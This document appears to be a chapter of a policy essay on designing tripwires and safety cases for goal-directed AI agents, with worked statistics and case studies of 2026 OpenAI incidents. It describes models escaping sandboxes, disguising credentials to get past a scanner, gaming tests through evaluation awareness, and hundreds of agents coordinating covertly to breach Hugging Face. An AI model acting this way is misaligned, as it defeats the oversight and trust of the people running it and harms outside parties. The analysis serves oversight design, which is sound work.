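A company can write a good ladder of responses and then fail to use it. Suppose the June score crosses the threshold, the sales director disputes the test, and the meeting ends without a decision. If the rule requires a decision before the agent is restricted, the agent stays unrestricted. The restriction should instead take effect unless a named person signs an exception that gives reasons and an expiry date.

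OpenAI has proposed a default of this kind for reinforcement learning (RL), the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for what it does. The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes a system that alerts a person on call and automatically pauses the affected run if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.

The person who approves exceptions shouldn't be the one who most wants the launch. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders, who also answer for its revenue, approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The company's September 2026 guidelines for RL training spread the power to refuse more widely. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the reviewers include a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist,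 and any one of them can veto a run.

Suppose that each of three reviewers would object to 60% of dangerous runs and 10% of safe ones, and that they judge independently. Then a run meets at least one objection with probability

dangerous: 1 − 0.4³ ≈ 94%

safe: 1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%.

A majority vote would stop only 65% of the dangerous runs, but also only 3% of the safe ones. Individual vetoes are therefore appropriate when a mistaken approval is much worse than a delay. The calculation also overstates how well vetoes work, since reviewers who read the same document will tend to overlook the same flaw. The guidelines partly address this by having another member of the team look for flaws in the argument, make a separate estimate of the risk, and write a dissenting report, to which the training team must reply.

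For the deadline, the developer needs to know how much harm could occur while she waits. If the June release were already in customers' hands, the earlier assumptions (100,000 cancellations a year and one serious incident per 500 continuations) would give

100,000 × 0.11 / 500 = 22 incidents a year,

or one every 17 days. Waiting two days to introduce approval would cost about 0.12 incidents on average, and waiting a month would cost 1.8.

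Two days would be too long for an agent that is already exceeding its scope on a live network. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that OpenAI found its improved monitoring would have raised an alarm more than 30 hours before the break-in. A team with two days to respond to that alarm could have met its deadline but acted after the break-in.

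### Telling outsiders

Outsiders can hold a company to its rule only if they learn that the tripwire has been triggered. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that staff from four outside organisations would work as embedded assessors. Critics quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) consider the assessors' access far narrower than the "employee-like access" that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for such work and that assessors can ask to speak to more people.

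Broad access would help assessors find problems that nobody has measured, but they need only four things to check a tripwire: the score, the threshold, the date the response began and any signed exception. The company can send these automatically, so that assessors are notified regardless of whom they're allowed to talk to.

Immediate publication is harder to justify. A company that expects press coverage after every trip has a reason to test less, and most trips are false positives. It seems better to notify an assessor or regulator within days and publish after the investigation. OpenAI's guidelines similarly call for prompt notice to affected third parties and public findings once the inquiry ends. But if an agent has already damaged someone's systems, the victims need to know at once.

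### Loosening a restriction

Suppose the company requires human approval when the agent continues more than 8% of cancelled projects and removes the requirement when the figure is 8% or less. It tests the agent on 400 cancelled projects a month, and the agent's true rate stays at 8%. The readings for six months might be 8.5%, 7.5%, 8.75%, 7.25%, 8.25% and 7.75%. The company would introduce human approval three times and remove it three times, although the agent hadn't changed. In the long run, it would reverse its decision in about half of all months. Each reversal would mean changing settings, sending customers new instructions, and hiring or dismissing approvers.

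A gap between the level that triggers the restriction and the level that lifts it prevents most of this switching. If the company lifts the restriction only when the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is below 8%, the agent must score 5.25% or less. An agent with a true rate of 8% would do so in 2% of tests, compared with 55% without the gap. An agent whose true rate had fallen to 4% would still pass the first retest 92% of the time.

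Repeated retests make a lucky pass more likely. At 2% per test, the 8% agent has about a 22% chance of passing at least once in a year. The rule should therefore require two passes in a row, with new scenarios in the second test. If the developer tightens restrictions based on the upper bound, as suggested earlier for reversible restrictions, she also needs a lower level for lifting them. Otherwise the restrictions will again switch on and off around the new cut-off.

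Testers must also remove the restriction inside the simulator before they retest. If the model still needs human approval to act, a low reading may only show that the approvers are stopping it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* says that safeguards which block a model's actions limit what the company can learn about how it would act without them. It also warns that evidence that established confidence in one generation of models may not be enough for the next. A model therefore shouldn't be cleared just because its predecessor was.

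OpenAI has set conditions of this kind for restarting its work. Constellation Research's *OpenAI* quotes the company's August 2026 statement that its largest planned RL run would wait while smaller runs produced more evidence of alignment. The company had also withdrawn a long-running model. It replayed environments in which that model had misbehaved, and the new controls caught far more of the misbehaviour. Replays are a sensible minimum, but they only test for failures that the company already knows about.

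The objection to a demanding reset rule is that restrictions accumulate and every false positive becomes more disruptive. The developer can reduce that disruption by retesting quickly, without accepting weaker evidence. A retest within three weeks, with a clear standard for passing, disrupts a harmless product less than a vague promise to review it later.

### Which controls should always be on

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) states that the company monitors "all internal deployments that use tools". A tripwire that responds by adding monitoring would therefore change little in those deployments. It could still extend monitoring to external deployments that the company doesn't yet cover, or require people to read more of what the software flags.

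Permanent monitoring starts before anything goes wrong and works even if the tripwire misses a problem. It also supplies some of the measurements that a tripwire needs. For example, OpenAI counts signs of misalignment during RL training and uses the counts to help decide whether to continue, change or pause a run. A company that started monitoring only after a trip would have only its simulator to rely on until then.

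The earlier worked example gives a rough test of which controls should be permanent. With the threshold at 0.64, the tripwire missed 17 worrying systems and correctly did not trip on 7,250 harmless ones, so about 1 in 430 of the systems that didn't trip needed restricting. Adding a control to all of them is worthwhile if the harm it prevents in one worrying system is more than about 430 times the burden of running it on one system. Reading more logs would pass this test if it prevented most of the harm, because its burden is a thousandth of the harm from a miss. A month's halt has a burden of a tenth of that harm, so it would fail badly even if it prevented all of the harm.

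Some limits on autonomy can also apply all the time. OpenAI now believes that frontier training should have no live internet access, whatever the model's scores. A company that sells agents could likewise always require a person to approve the deletion of a customer's backups, because such requests are rare and the damage is permanent. But if it required approval for every action, its product would no longer be an agent. Halts, bans on expansion, and tight limits on tools and task length should apply only when a threshold is crossed, though the means of halting must always be in place.

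A trigger is also useful even where a control is already permanent, because it requires somebody to find out by a set date why the reading rose, which a monitor running in the background does not.

### Tripwires and safety cases

Under a tripwire, work continues until a test gives a bad result, whereas a safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, who must argue that the work is safe before it goes ahead. *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* notes that aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes that no frontier RL run should continue without structured safety documentation. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can soon be as rigorous as those for aircraft, because each new level of capability brings previously unseen behaviour.

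The September guidelines cover only RL training, not use of the finished model. But by November, OpenAI also required an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent, and a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use or from internal use to release.

The two arrangements differ most when evidence is missing. Suppose the company's simulator breaks a week before launch. Under a tripwire, there is no score to cross the threshold, so the agent ships unless the rule counts a missing test as a trip. Under a safety case, the developer has no evidence to support her argument, so she has to delay the launch. A safety case can also address dangers that the simulator doesn't test for, and it requires the developer to explain why a good score should be trusted.

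The argument for a tripwire is that it leaves less room for persuasion than a safety case does. The people who write a safety case usually want the project to go ahead, and a fluent argument can rest on a weak premise, as outside reviewers found with Google DeepMind's argument from inability. A count of cancelled projects takes little effort to repeat and is easy to compare between releases. Safety cases also take time. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, tie each one to a particular context, so a new tool or a new kind of customer may require a new argument. OpenAI admits that its requirements slow its releases. thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, isn't sure that the company's proposals would be enough, but thinks implementing them fully would be far better than current practice.

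A developer can get most of both benefits by writing the tripwire into the safety case. The case would state that it holds only while the agent's score stays below the threshold. If the score crossed it, permission for the work would lapse until somebody revised the argument. OpenAI's guidelines already require the company to begin a prepared plan to pause all affected runs if a new finding could invalidate a safety case. A threshold fixed in advance would define one kind of finding that triggers this plan.

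Suppose reviewers wrongly approve 10% of worrying systems, and the tripwire misses 24% of them, as it did in the example with a 10% false positive rate. If the errors are independent, only 2.4% of worrying systems get past both. If the safety case relies on the same simulator as the tripwire, the errors won't be independent, and the figure could be as high as 10%. The safety case should therefore rest partly on other evidence, such as records of how the agent behaved in supervised use.

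The combination also gives a simple reset rule. Crossing the numerical threshold is enough to impose a restriction, because that has to happen quickly. To lift the restriction, the developer needs a better number and a written argument that the reviewers accept.

### A specimen tripwire

This policy for the project-management agent uses the 5% and 20% limits from the earlier risk calculation. It leaves out monitoring, which is always on.

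> Before each release and every three months, testers will run the complete product on 400 simulated projects and cancel each one halfway. The tripwire trips if the test is late or if the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of cancelled projects that the agent continues exceeds 5%. Starting within two days of a trip, a person must approve every action the agent takes outside the test environment. Testers will run 2,000 more projects within ten days, and the company may not add customers, teams or tools until they finish. If the agent continues more than 20% of the projects, all use stops within an hour. Restrictions start automatically, and only the head of safety may grant an exception, in writing and for at most 14 days. The outside assessor receives every score, trip and exception within two days. Restrictions end when two consecutive tests of 1,000 projects, half of them new, give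 upper bounds below 4% and all three senior reviewers accept a written safety case.

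## Keeping developers and models from gaming the measure

Under the specimen policy, the company has to hire approvers and turn away new customers if its agent continues too many cancelled projects in the simulator. Its staff will therefore want a low score whether or not the agent has become better at stopping. This problem is usually called Goodhart's law. In the popular version, a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The economist Charles Goodhart originally observed, in 1975, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control.

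### Four ways a score can stop tracking goal pursuit

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four variants: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. All four can affect a goal-directedness score, and they need different remedies.

In the regressional variant, people who select for a good score also select for luck. Suppose the company tests ten candidate versions of its agent on 400 cancelled projects each and releases the one with the lowest score. The candidates' true rates average 8%, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and the noise in each test has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. On average, the winner will score about 5.4%, but its true rate will be about 7.1%. This error occurs even if nobody cheats, and the company can correct it by retesting the winner on new projects and using only the second score.

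The extremal variant arises when a score moves outside the range where anyone has checked it. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than its design allows. A stop-order test could have a similar fault. A weak agent that scores low probably does stop when told to, but an agent that can recognise a simulator might score low by stopping only in simulators. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this variant as harder to anticipate than the regressional one, because the change can be sharp and come with little warning.

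In the causal variant, someone changes the score without changing what it was supposed to indicate. For example, an engineer might add a filter that ends the session whenever a message contains the word "cancel". The score falls to zero, and customers are better off. But the agent may still continue when a customer writes "we've decided against this after all", so the score no longer indicates how the agent responds to correction in general.

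In the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law, someone whose aims differ from the rule-setter's exploits the rule. One example is the cobra effect, named after a possibly untrue story that the authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and people began to breed them. A tripwire similarly gives the product team a reason to produce low scores. The model may be a second adversary if its training has rewarded it for whatever graders mark highly.

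Lowering the score can be useless or harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that this depends on how the gap between the measure and the true goal is distributed. The danger is greater when large gaps are fairly common. Sampling noise in a 400-run test rarely exceeds 3 or 4 percentage points. But a model that behaves well only in tests could score 0% whatever its true rate, so this kind of error seems more dangerous. The proof doesn't show how common such models are.

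### What a developer under pressure might do

Most ways of lowering the score have an innocent version, so the rule should prevent them without anyone having to prove bad faith.

The easiest way to game the measure is weak elicitation, which in a propensity test means giving the agent little reason or opportunity to misbehave. Testers might end each simulated session after 20 minutes to save money, while customers leave the agent running for two days. Google DeepMind's sabotage tests showed that test conditions can easily determine the result. The rule should require testers to use the prompts, tools and session lengths that customers used in a recent month.

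Developers who retest until the score passes can succeed by chance alone, as explained earlier, but a log that records every run from its start makes this visible. Discarding runs as faulty is harder to spot. Suppose testers inspect only the 44 runs in which the June agent continued, and discard 11 of them because the simulator had glitches. The score falls from 11% (44 of 400) to 8.5% (33 of 389). Someone who doesn't know the results should decide which runs to discard.

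A developer can also lower the score by training the agent on the test itself. Suppose she trains it on the simulator's projects and its score falls from 11% to 1%, but in a second simulator that she didn't use for training, the score falls only from 11% to 9%. Most of the improvement was therefore specific to the first simulator. She should still correct the fault, but she needs to use different scenarios for training the agent and for measuring it.

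Developers can also game the measure by dividing one agent into parts that each score low, like the planner and its five workers in the earlier example. Engineers often split agents for good reasons, such as using a cheaper model for the simple steps, so the rule shouldn't forbid splitting. It can instead define the tested unit as everything that runs in response to one customer instruction.

Finally, a developer can redefine the threshold or change which releases need a test. When Google upgraded its Deep Think model, critics asked why it had published no safety results. According to *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Google said the capability increase didn't trigger its framework's requirements, but that it had run extra safety tests and would share them.

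### The threshold that Gemini 3 Pro did not reach

When a developer redefines a threshold, the change is hard to judge because a responsible developer would also revise a bad threshold. In August 2025, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* put that model at the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk, and the company added safeguards. It revised its framework in September, and in November it reported that a newer model, Gemini 3 Pro, had not reached the alert threshold under the revised framework, which Google DeepMind calls "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm".

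The critical level behind the old alert threshold applied to a model that could substantially increase the ability of someone with few resources to cause a mass casualty event. The new level applies to a model that, in a set of reference scenarios, helps people with low to medium resources enough to add severe expected harm. The new level also covers people with more resources, but it is probably harder to meet because expected harm also depends on how likely people are to try and to succeed.

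Gemini 3 Pro doesn't seem to have had less knowledge than Deep Think. It did notably better on one set of biology questions and showed no significant change on another. But experts found that its longer answers added little to what is already on the web and lacked the detail that someone with limited resources would need. Google DeepMind also considered early results from a laboratory trial with novices, which used an older Gemini model.

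The company's explanation is plausible, because answering questions well is not enough to cause a disaster. The company also kept its safeguards for this risk and reported that Gemini 3 Pro was still over the alert threshold for cyberattacks. Both facts count against the idea that it revised the framework just to get clean results.

Even so, outsiders can't tell whether the model or the threshold made the difference. They have only two of the four verdicts they would need:

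| Model | Old alert threshold | New alert threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Reached | Not given |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Not given | Not reached |

The revision changed the verdict only if Gemini 3 Pro would have been above the old threshold. In that case, an outsider would have to judge whether the new threshold is better. To do that, she would need to see the reference scenarios, the amount of harm that counts as severe, and the estimates of how much each model adds to that harm. She would also need to know whether the company set the new alert threshold before or after it saw Gemini 3 Pro's results.

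Google DeepMind withholds the details of its threat models to prevent misuse, which is a good reason. But it could still show the scenarios to an evaluator bound to secrecy, and it could publish the two missing verdicts without helping anyone build a weapon. The company still hasn't settled the question of scale either. The GovAI review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticizes the April 2026 version for not explaining how significant harm differs from severe harm.

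Designers of a goal-directedness tripwire can avoid this dispute. When the company changes the test or threshold, it should use both the old and new versions for at least one release and publish both verdicts. The stricter verdict should stand until an outsider has reviewed the change.

### When the model recognises the test

A model can distort the score without anyone at the company intending it. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes a study with Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming. In an experimental OpenAI training run, evaluation awareness in the model's written reasoning rose from 2% to 20.6%.

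That rise could be enough to keep a tripwire from tripping. Suppose an agent continues 10% of cancelled projects in ordinary use but never does so when it recognises a test. Its measured rate is then

10% × (1 − share of tests it recognises).

If the agent recognises 2% of tests, it scores 9.8%, which would have tripped the company's original 8% threshold. If it recognises 20.6%, its score falls to 7.9%, below that threshold, even though it treats customers exactly as before. The true effect could be larger, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

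The same study trained two OpenAI models to avoid covert actions such as lying and sabotage. The rate of these actions fell from 13.0% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. However, the researchers found that evaluation awareness reduces covert behaviour, so some of the improvement may appear only in tests.

Later measurements point the same way, though they come from different tests and don't form a single trend. Anthropic reported in its September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the model said it suspected it was being tested in about 13% of its conversations with an automated auditor. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) mentions further joint work with OpenAI, which found that awareness of evaluation and oversight affects how models behave. That work also found that, during reinforcement learning, models can increasingly favour what the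 grader prefers over what the user asked for.

The testers should therefore report the rate of evaluation awareness next to the score. If the score falls while awareness rises, the company shouldn't count the fall towards lifting a restriction. More realistic tests would help, but probably not enough. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very difficult to make test results informative outside the test's specific settings.

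### What a company can do by itself

A company can withhold its test scenarios from the people who train the model. For some of its safety evaluations, Google DeepMind gives the model team the main findings but never the prompts. This protection weakens over time, because each time the team changes the model in response to a finding, it adapts the model a little to the hidden test. The company therefore needs to replace some scenarios regularly.

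Secret tests are also harder for outsiders to trust. One solution is for the company to publish a digital fingerprint of the test files, a short code that would change if anyone altered a word. When the company retires and releases the files, anyone can confirm that they are the ones it used.

Using several measures makes gaming harder if they fail for different reasons. If three measures each have an independent 30% chance of a misleadingly low reading, all three will be misleadingly low only 2.7% of the time. But three simulators are hardly better than one if the model recognises all of them, so at least one measure should come from real use, such as a count of customers' projects that the agent continued after they were cancelled.

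A change in the relationship between two measures can also be a warning. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who trains students in general test-taking skills, which tends to weaken the correlation between their scores on two different tests. If the simulator score and the customer count have always moved together and then stop, at least one of them has probably stopped measuring what it used to.

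A rule against using the score as a training target is sensible but easy to break by accident. A company that trains ten versions and keeps the one with the lowest score has optimised for the score without training on it. Only someone with access to the training records can check whether the company followed the rule. Apollo Research will have some of that access at OpenAI, where it is investigating whether training gives models an incentive to subvert oversight.

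If the company published raw results for every version it tested, including those it never released, outsiders could spot most of the tricks described above. It could publish counts for each type of scenario without revealing the scenarios themselves. Companies have reasons to publish less. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, on the heavy redactions in METR's report about the speed of Anthropic's research. He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that the details are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. Both are weak reasons to withhold a count of cancelled projects.

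### Evaluators inside the company

All of these remedies depend on the company following its own rules. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed outside evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman promised the same at OpenAI. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who test only the finished model can miss dangers that arise earlier, during internal use. These outsiders also can't see whether a company's monitors cover all of that use.

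Anthropic started embedded evaluation with Accenture, a consulting firm. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company says it expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Accenture has the resources to do a lot of testing, but it already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

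METR is better placed in this respect because it takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free use of their models. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access" and would publish the results of its risk assessments.

OpenAI named its four assessors in November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their assignments are narrower:

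| Assessor | Assignment | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert safeguards; six people for four months | Can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Covers one run; the scope of a second assessment is not yet agreed |
| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests; six weeks | Can't publish results on models used only inside the company |
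| Goodfire | Analysis of models' internals during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce's assignment is the closest to checking a tripwire, because its staff will review the tests themselves and many records of past runs. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI decides on requests for more access, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce's full findings, including those on internal models, go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That reporting is valuable, but it leaves the public uninformed about internal models, which have the fewest outside users to notice a problem.

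In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi argues that a larger gap is that none of the four assignments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Somebody checking a tripwire has to answer that question, so besides the four items listed earlier, she needs the log of every run, the threshold's history and a list of the scenarios used in training.

Evaluators also need to be free to report bad results. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two unnamed people who say that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replies that this doesn't describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it has worked with before control their own conclusions. It reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI says it redacts only confidential information.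 Its agreement with Apollo Research doesn't allow redactions just because a finding is unfavourable.

Evaluators depend on the company to invite them back, even when it has no formal control over them. METR and Redwood Research investigated the break-in at Hugging Face from inside OpenAI, and they stand by their findings. But they told readers that they had worried about deterring developers from bringing in outsiders after serious incidents, and that this worry had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

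Employees may be cautious too. OpenAI fired three safety researchers closely involved with that investigation, apparently over how they shared information with outside partners. Whether or not the company was right, their former colleagues may now tell assessors less. One of the three, Tomek Korbak, wrote in a post quoted by Boise State Public Radio that embedded auditing fails if auditors are merely "hired to do a specific job".

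### Audits and the lesson from car emissions

A legal requirement can stop a company from ending an inconvenient review. In the White House Accord, signed in September 2026, the main AI companies promised independent evaluation, but the accord is voluntary and doesn't specify how evaluators should work. Illinois's SB 315, by contrast, legally requires audits.

An audit is useful only if the company's rule is specific enough to break. If a framework says the company "may" add monitoring, almost any conduct complies. The specimen tripwire specifies the number of projects, a threshold and a deadline, so an auditor could quickly find a violation. But a company that expects an audit has a reason to write vaguer rules, so a law that requires audits should also require companies to state their measures, thresholds and responses in advance.

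Car manufacturers have faced similar incentives for decades. Until 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised the official laboratory test and fully controlled emissions only during the test. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. In a study for the International Council on Clean Transportation, researchers at West Virginia University exposed the problem by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. One car emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted what it had done after regulators threatened to withhold approval for its 2016 models.

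People the manufacturer hadn't chosen caught the software by testing cars in normal driving, with the backing of a regulator that could block sales. A stricter laboratory limit would not have caught it. The European Union later added a road test to its approval process, starting with new models in September 2017. At first a car could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road, and regulators later reduced this to 1.43 times. New diesel cars have since become much cleaner in real driving.

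An AI developer can set a similar limit on the gap between an agent's behavior in tests and in real use. Suppose the project-management agent keeps working on 4% of cancelled projects in the simulator but 9% when customers use it. The ratio is 2.25, so with a limit of 2.1, the company could no longer use the simulator score to show that the agent is acceptable. A random sample of 1,000 projects that customers cancelled would measure a 9% rate to within about 2 percentage points.

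A car's exhaust is easy to find, but an agent is harder to check because it might continue a cancelled project on a system where nobody keeps records. Customers may also refuse to share their logs. The company should require customers to keep and share basic records of cancellations as a condition of using the agent, and let an outside evaluator draw the sample.

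## Testing the design against the incidents of 2026

Three incidents at OpenAI in 2026 can serve as a rough test of the design. OpenAI withdrew its staff's access to a long-running model, agents it was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, and the company shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. For each incident, a designer can ask what OpenAI could have measured beforehand, whether that measurement would have crossed a reasonable threshold, what response would have followed, and whether the response would have helped.

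We can answer the first question fairly well from the records. The other answers are judgements about things that didn't happen, and hindsight makes those judgements look easier than they were. Something went wrong in all three cases, so we also can't tell from them how often the same rule would have restricted a harmless model.

### The long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a general-purpose model built to work alone for very long periods. In one internal evaluation, the model had to find a way to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told it to post its results only to Slack, but the benchmark's instructions were to submit them publicly on GitHub. The model followed the benchmark, spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, and then published its results. Earlier models had given up when they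 faced the same restriction.

In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to its problem. When a security scanner blocked it, the model disguised a credential to get past the scanner and told the user it was doing so.

OpenAI's existing tests had missed this behaviour. A test that counted how often the model left its sandbox when the sandbox blocked its task would have been better, but only if the runs were long enough. Suppose the model takes an hour on average to find a way out and is equally likely to find it at any moment. The test would reveal the behaviour in 28% of 20-minute runs and 86% of two-hour runs.

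Since earlier models gave up, the normal rate of escapes was probably close to zero. Suppose the threshold was 1% and the developer used the upper-bound rule. A single escape in 400 runs would have tripped the tripwire, because the upper bound on the escape rate would have been 1.4%. A test with long runs would probably have tripped it, provided that some tasks gave the model a reason to leave. Testers might not have thought of such a task, but the GitHub escape happened during an evaluation that the company was running anyway. Counting escapes in every capability evaluation would take very little extra work.

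The escape has a partly innocent explanation, because the model had two conflicting instructions. OpenAI also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them to remember kept them within bounds for longer. Testers could check for forgetting by asking the model, late in a run, what it isn't allowed to do. If it correctly states a rule it has already broken, it hasn't simply forgotten. Forgetting can't explain the scanner case, since the model described what it was getting around.

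A trip would have restricted the system's autonomy, and shorter tasks alone might have prevented the GitHub post. But the benefit would probably have been modest, because OpenAI had given few people access, was monitoring them, and paused access when it saw the problem. The harm was also small. The company quickly closed the GitHub submission, although other entrants had already seen the method and used it to set new records.

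The tripwire might have made more difference to the restart. Before restoring limited access, OpenAI ran replays and judged everything its new safeguards missed to be of low severity. In one of these cases, the model tried unsuccessfully to get into other employees' machines, with no good reason to do so.

That attempt did little harm, but a measure of unauthorised action should count it. thezvi argues that an attempt should count as an incident even if something prevents it. This is clearly right for a measure of propensity, because a blocked attempt is as informative about the model's tendencies as a successful one. The specimen policy's reset rule would also have required the company to get two good results that included new scenarios, so access would probably have returned later than it did. It is doubtful that the delay would have prevented any harm, since OpenAI reported no serious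 circumvention in the first several weeks after the restart.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must attack a piece of software through one specified flaw. The company had disabled some safeguards to measure the agents' full ability. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that agents had improvised inside an internal software store. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were of GPT-5.6 Sol.

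Many of these agents had tasks that nobody could complete in the required way. They had worked out the answers by a forbidden method, but believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject the answers. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer did not check the transcripts, so the agents could have submitted the answers they already had.

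METR used AI to label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. The AI labelled 97 as aiming to get access to the scorer or information about it, and 21 as aiming to help other agents or the group. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels carefully. They did most of their analysis with GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, and worry that it described the agents too charitably.

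#### What OpenAI could have measured

*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that, in one training run that contributed to the research model, agents probed systems outside their task and communicated without permission increasingly often, and that training reinforced some of the probing. A cumulative-sum chart is designed to detect this kind of steady rise. However, OpenAI found the trends after the incident, using monitors it had improved with lessons from it. To use such a chart in May, a team would first have had to think of counting these behaviours.

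It would have had some help, because there were visible warnings. OpenAI's technical report gives the dates:

- 12 May: An agent in training leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file.
- 26 May: Agents reach the internet in a way OpenAI didn't intend. At around this time, an internal team notices message-board activity and forbidden internet access.
- 27 June: A security alert leads staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents are using the message board. The on-call staff advise that the run doesn't need to stop.
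- 4–7 July: The agents' activity crashes the software store. OpenAI takes it offline, blocks the weaknesses it has found, and resumes testing.
- 8 July: Agents find another way to leave each other messages.
- 11–13 July: Agents break into Hugging Face's systems.
- 19 July: Another alert starts the investigation that uncovers the breach.

Whether the two rates would have crossed a numerical threshold depends on its value. But some actions, such as leaving an isolated environment, are serious enough to set the threshold at a single confirmed case. That rule would have tripped by 26 May, 46 days before the attack began. This is still a judgement, though a fairly safe one. The technical report acknowledges that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

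A rule based on single events also catches behaviour that is too rare for an ordinary test. If one agent in 10,000 finds a way out, the chance of this happening at least once is only 4% in a test of 400 runs, but 86% in an evaluation with 20,000 agents. The company therefore has to apply the rule during large training and evaluation runs as well as before release.

#### Whether a response would have helped

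Under the response ladder, OpenAI would have had a few hours to cut the agents' outside access, and would have halted the run if they resisted. Halting on 27 June would probably have delayed the attack, but might not have prevented it. OpenAI interrupted testing in early July, and agents had a new message board about a day after testing resumed. The company had repaired the software without finding out whether the agents would look for another workaround.

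A halt in late May looks more promising. The agents that rebuilt the board had trained while the first board and the unintended internet access existed. Stopping then would have denied them some of that experience and might have prevented training from rewarding it, though this might not have been enough.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the company as both missing warnings and failing to act on them. The second failure matters more for the design. On 27 June, people had the alert and knew which run had caused it, but let the run continue. If the run had stopped automatically unless a named person signed an exception, someone would have had to justify continuing it.

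OpenAI also raised this model's persistence on purpose. CyberScoop quotes the company describing it as "trained to be highly persistent and diligent in its work". Staff could easily have dismissed a rise in persistence as a sign that training had succeeded, but the model still needed closer monitoring even though the rise was intended.

#### Whether a score for one model could have foreseen the group

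Testing agents one at a time can show how often an agent tries to open a forbidden channel, but not how many others would use it, because a lone agent has no existing channel to find. In July, one agent posted the first request for help on the main board, and within a few hours more than 50 agents were using the board. METR found that of 533 agents active there before the attack began, over 90% joined in. The group's behaviour therefore depended on a rare discovery and a very common reaction to it.

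Testers could measure the common reaction by leaving an agent a message that seems to come from another agent and asks for something outside its task, then counting how often it complies. OpenAI found that its agents didn't consistently distrust goals they received from each other. In one case, an agent recognised that it shouldn't harm an outside company's systems and paused, but another agent told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes.

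A single-agent score might even have fallen, because some agents risked failing their own tasks, or accepted failure, to gather information for the others. They would have scored as less goal-directed on any measure of how fully an agent pursues its assigned task, even though the group was pursuing a forbidden goal very effectively. In our judgement, a single-agent score could have warned OpenAI about the escapes but not about a coordinated attack by hundreds of agents. Detecting the potential for such an attack would have required a test with several agents in one environment.

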